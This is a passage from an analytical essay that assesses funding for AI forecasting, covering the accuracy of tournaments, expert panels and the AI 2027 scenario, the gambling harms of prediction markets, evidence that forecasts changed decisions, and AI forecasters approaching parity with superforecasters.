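*Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us*, another LessWrong post, supports his preference. It compares forecasting to a precise laser that somebody still has to point. Practice improves a forecaster's answers to the questions they have chosen, but does little to help them choose questions. A scenario can show which events would matter, and forecasters can then estimate how likely those events are.

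The executive director of the Swift Centre, a former Treasury adviser, makes a similar complaint about governments in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so they have little use for precise forecasts on questions they didn't ask. A senior official may send back a bare percentage in a briefing as too technical before it reaches the minister. The director thinks the benefit comes when two people in the same meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

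On this view, funders should have paid for training and advice inside institutions. The Swift Centre's director had interested the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials, but could not raise money for the workshops or for the six months it would take to get through procurement. A year later, the director was helping the Centre with funded research into what stops officials using forecasts, though the director felt they already knew the answer. The Swift Centre sells training and advice, so its director has an interest in the conclusion, but the account suggests that funders found it easier to pay for research than for training and advice.

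Funders did support work with institutions. ARLIS and RAND both received millions for platforms intended to serve policymakers. But someone who has run internal prediction markets for companies and governments since 2006 warned in the forum debate that $8 million, about what ARLIS received, pays for little inside a federal agency. The commenter, who has had more than 150 clients, said that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. If managers ignore forecasts that threaten their position, workshops may not help much. The commenter would fund research on getting leaders to commit in advance to how a forecast will change a decision.

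A simpler proposal is to pay good forecasters directly to answer important questions, or to subsidise markets on those questions. Abramovitch argued that if forecasting were useful, most of the money would already be spent this way instead of on platforms. Someone replied on LessWrong that this was like hiring a team of encyclopedia writers instead of funding Wikipedia. The comparison is a good argument for funding one or two platforms that anybody can use, but a weak one for continuing to fund new ones.

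Paying directly for forecasts need not cost much. Abramovitch would ask three smart people. Eva Vivalt answered that even five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd, and ten capture more. In her data, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60%, for a total reduction of about 84%. She added that funders know this only because somebody paid for research on forecasting. However, her forecasters often know the subject well, and another commenter doubted that a general platform would do as well on technical questions. An analyst replying to *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* estimated that returns diminish steeply beyond about $100,000 per forecast, and said that clients learn more from questioning the forecaster about assumptions than from the published number.

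The Swift Centre forecaster who avoids unpaid forecasting would have preferred many small experiments in mechanism design, or devising rules that lead people to reveal what they know and act on it. A LessWrong commenter recalled one of Hanson's ideas for spending $1 million, a market that would estimate how a company's share price would change if a particular person replaced its chief executive. If a company acted on the estimate and did well, shareholders elsewhere might demand such markets too. As with markets on AI safeguards, the price would reflect correlation as well as the effect of the change. Still, an experiment on this scale would cost far less than another large platform, and it would be easier to tell if it failed.

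### Drawing people away from direct work

An older objection concerns researchers' time. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three propositions. These were that advanced AI would arrive by 2043, that it would arrive by 2100, and that, if it arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the prize would tempt people away from looking for ways to prevent an AI disaster, which even a perfect forecast would not do.

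The critic invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes how much faster a whole system gets when one part of it speeds up. If choosing between research strategies takes up 10% of a project, doing it instantly makes the whole project only about 1.11 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.9). The critic also suspected that the choice depends more on whether a strategy is technically plausible than on when advanced AI will arrive. Forecasters learn a good deal about AI from safety research, more than safety researchers learn from forecasts.

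The argument from Amdahl's law assumes that the project is worth doing, and respondents disputed that assumption. If the Future Fund had concluded that the danger was very high, it might have moved almost all its money to AI, which would matter far more than a small gain in speed. Work on the probabilities might also show that AI safety deserved less attention. One respondent said that forecasts of nuclear risk had already affected some decisions. The critic soon gave the general arguments less weight and thought that the facts of each case would usually decide the matter. Those arguments are strongest for someone who could do good safety research and already believes it is the top priority, and weaker for someone like a lawyer with a gift for prediction, who gives up much less by forecasting.

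### Possible harms

Gambling was the harm commenters raised most often. One said that Kalshi had become a way to bring sports betting into every US state, and another mentioned bankruptcies and violence between partners. A rough estimate in the Effective Altruism Forum thread put gambling-related suicides at 72,000 a year worldwide, compared with 2.6 million deaths from alcohol and more than 7 million from tobacco. The estimate was based on a guess that gambling plays a part in 10% of suicides, which is between the figures of 4.2% for the Australian state of Victoria and 19.4% for Hong Kong. It covered all gambling, not just prediction markets.

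AI safety funders bear little responsibility for this damage, since they mostly paid for sites where people forecast without staking money. But some defenders credit early forecasting research with the rise of Kalshi and Polymarket, and anyone who claims that as a success also has to accept that the research is partly responsible for the damage. Rosenberg wrote that much of the impact of prediction markets seems negative.

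Forecasters may also do harm by helping AI companies. When a member of the Swift Centre mentioned advising leading AI developers, one commenter replied that working with almost any of them supports a dangerous acceleration of AI development, but conceded that the case for the opposite view was nearly as strong. The Swift Centre member could not give details, but indicated that the work was of the same kind as testing models for dangerous behaviour. Another participant said that plenty of other AI safety groups also work with the companies. Even if such work is harmful, that gives donors little reason to prefer those groups to forecasters.

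Abramovitch also thinks AI 2027 made such aggressive predictions that AI safety advocates will lose credibility, like the boy who cried wolf, even if the predictions are given twice as long to come true. In the scenario, most of the staff at a leading AI company can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, and a robot economy has spread over large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Abramovitch offered to bet that robots would occupy less than 20% of the oceans at the end of 2032.

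Lifland said he was quite worried about this too, though very uncertain how serious it was. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the robots would exceed Abramovitch's limit. He guessed that if AI made most of the company's staff redundant in 2030 instead of 2027, many people would still give the authors some credit, since many readers had understood that the scenario was not a confident prediction of dates. He granted that people might have received the scenario kindly only because events had so far resembled it. Abramovitch thought it was too early to claim that events had resembled it.

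This risk counts against Lifland's own proposal to favour scenarios over probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance loses little credibility if it doesn't happen, but many people will remember a vivid story with dates as a prediction, however uncertain its authors said they were.

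## Whether funded forecasts were accurate and changed decisions

A safety funder wants forecasts that are accurate, that somebody acts on, and that nobody would have produced without a grant. Accuracy is now the easiest of these to check, because many of the AI questions forecasters answered between 2022 and 2025 have known answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The oldest large test is FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 answering questions about catastrophes and the trends behind them. FRI designed the contest to encourage accurate forecasts and reasoning that made other participants more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

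By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
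| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, which earns a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts had given it 8.6%, which earns 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have earned 0.25. A single miss like this proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the superforecasters gave low odds to all four results. Their figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four if the results were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so this was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

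Participants were too optimistic about at least one technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend. FRI points out that the questions favoured such rules, because many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

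FRI had also hoped to learn whose views on human extinction to trust. It found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

### A survey of one year's progress

People did better in a survey that covered a single year. The website AI Digest asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and got 421 entries, mostly from people who followed it on X or read its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior and reports that half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

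| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
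| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents forecast the benchmarks well but revenue poorly. When they gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, it did so 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, but only 58% of the time for revenue. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" during the year, which respondents had thought only 30% likely. That forecast matters more to a safety funder than a small error on a coding benchmark.

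The survey's leaderboard is weak evidence about whom to believe. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results, but the survey had only about a dozen questions, and with hundreds of entrants, some people near the top will have been lucky. Suppose the better of two forecasters has a 60% chance of scoring higher on any given question. Over five independent questions, the better forecaster wins the majority only 68% of the time, and it would take about 65 questions to raise that to 95%. Questions about AI are also not independent, because one strong new model can lift every benchmark at once, so a year's survey provides less information than the same number of independent questions would.

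Epoch AI found that the small gap between people with shorter and longer timelines on the benchmark questions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The 2026 edition of the survey, which closed in January, also covers how much AI speeds up research.

### The expert panel

The survey and the tournament had different time horizons and different participants, so comparing them does not show whether experts forecast well over short periods. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better suited to testing this. FRI asks the same people questions every month for three years, starting in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised the panel's first report after a critic showed that it had misread a question about other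 people's eventual verdict as one about the panellists' own probabilities. The report's early figure of a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 is therefore best not used.

So far the panel has underestimated how quickly AI would improve, even over short periods. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, as FRI acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

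Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the panel, collected many more examples in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most, but AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026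 OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

Todd blames some of his errors on caution about trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old and new rates, when the new rate continued. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

In his reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Rosenberg conceded that he had been underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI benchmarks. He thinks documenting their mistake was useful, but that identifying experts whom people should trust would be much more helpful. FRI is trying to identify "top AI forecasters" from LEAP, and monthly surveys should eventually give it enough questions to do so.

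This record affects how much weight to put on the panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. FRI defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, while superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. People often quote such years without mentioning that they apply only if the panellists do agree before 2100. If half of the median expert's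 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by then is about 40%.

Forecasters who expected AI to reach benchmark scores later than it did may well expect AGI too late as well, but not necessarily. The definition of AGI requires AI to do nearly everything in every desk job, and the panel has forecast economic effects better than test scores. Over nine months, the panel's superforecasters also raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity.

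### How AI 2027 has done

AI 2027, a detailed scenario by a handful of authors, has held up better than most of the panel's forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event placed two years into it would take two years and eight months.

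The authors grade their own forecasts and choose which measures to count, so these percentages are rough. They do list their misses. The public worries about AI much less than they predicted, and China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort. Their revenue forecast was too low. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, according to Todd's figures.

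In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that events had moved faster than the AI 2027 scenario on one important measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. If METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Abramovitch's fear that AI 2027 would discredit its allies looks much less justified than it did in April, though the scenario's strangest predictions, such as robots spreading over the oceans, can't be tested for years.

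### Evidence of changed decisions

FRI offers one public example of its forecasts helping to change a decision. Participants in its 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that people who disagreed about AI's impact did not disagree about benchmark progress, so high scores would not settle their argument. Rosenberg says FRI heard that these results played a role in Coefficient Giving's launch of a call for better AI benchmarks, and the public write-up of the call cites the tournament.

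A citation would show that the staff who wrote the call knew the work, but not what they would have done without it. Anyone who followed model scores could have seen that benchmarks were saturating. The other result is harder to get another way, because it requires forecasts from people on both sides of the argument. But Coefficient Giving is also FRI's largest funder, so a donor learning from its own grantee provides little evidence about demand from anyone else.

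The case also shows that a wrong forecast can still lead to a sensible choice. Participants underestimated how quickly AI would master the benchmarks, but a correct forecast would only have made new benchmarks more urgent. FRI's influence is also visible, to a lesser extent, in Coefficient Giving's later call, on AI for forecasting. Applicants proposing a new test of forecasting accuracy had to argue that it would improve on existing ones, including FRI's ForecastBench.

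Most of the remaining public evidence consists of citations. Rosenberg lists citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, RAND reports, and articles in the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and Bloomberg. Citations in reports for policymakers are stronger evidence than press mentions, since officials may rely on them, but a reader can see a forecast in any of these places without changing a decision.

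Attention is even weaker evidence that forecasts changed decisions. Almost a million people visited AI 2027's website in its first weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and its team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Some of those people may have changed jobs or policies afterwards, but we can't tell which ones from a visitor count.

FRI's largest claims, that it influenced AI companies and US national security officials, rest on the confidential evidence. Rosenberg says that the company policies concerned which safeguards more capable models need, and that the officials were interested in ForecastBench's results. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether FRI's work changed any policy or only attracted interest.

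A forecast can also change a decision without improving it. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* said research on the difficulty of growing meat in laboratories, some of it by Open Philanthropy, had steered millions of dollars towards better uses such as cage-free campaigns. Another commenter doubted that the research had moved people in the right direction. Eva Vivalt described a use of forecasts whose benefits are easier to measure. Economists can use forecasts of an experiment's result to decide how many participants they need, which could save money on every trial.

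### What would exist without grants

If the grants stopped, commercial markets would still price sport, elections and a few AI questions. Safety funders want answers to other questions, such as how AI changes the danger from biological weapons, or what a given safeguard would achieve. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets have been slow to offer "what if" questions because they have to refund everyone if the condition never comes about, and because such questions attract fewer customers than sports betting.

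AI forecasters are a more serious substitute. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced an ongoing test of them, and an Open Philanthropy grant pays for three years of its upkeep. The systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot have been in their training data. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and RAND's platform.

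Early in 2026 superforecasters still led AI by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's worth of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up around November, but it did so sooner. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first, with a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap this large would turn up 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. LEAP's members seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress here too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat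 the human baseline in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

Good Judgment disputes the result, though it has an interest in doing so because it sells superforecasters' work. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from one exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. The objection is fair, and FRI itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. FRI planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

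Metaculus avoids this problem by setting people and bots the same new questions each season. Its professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. The lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, which is far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

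AI systems may get some of this skill from human forecasters. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries, compared each entry's accuracy with that of the market prices available to the systems. It found that 437 entries were significantly less accurate than the prices and none was clearly more accurate. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. If AI systems rely this heavily on human forecasters' prices, they will do worse on questions that no platform covers, including many that safety funders care about. Three of the four platforms that supplied the prices have received money from safety funders or effective altruist investors.

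AI forecasters also have trouble with conditional questions and questions about AI, which matter most here. Alexander reports that FRI tested them about a year ago and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought they still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. It is hard to score a forecast about a policy that nobody adopted, so FRI is now running tests in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. On questions about AI, AI forecasters have made the same mistake as humans. In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

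Cheap AI forecasts remove much of the reason to pay people to answer ordinary questions, or to build another site to collect their answers. Hiring superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Start-ups now sell AI forecasts instead, and Alexander thinks that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so donors may not need to pay for forecasters at all. Grants would be better spent on independent tests of AI forecasts, because the companies selling them benefit from flattering results, and on panels such as LEAP, which record opinions that nobody can collect later. Metaculus can argue that it supplies current human scores and prices for AI systems to use, which would justify keeping it running at a modest size.
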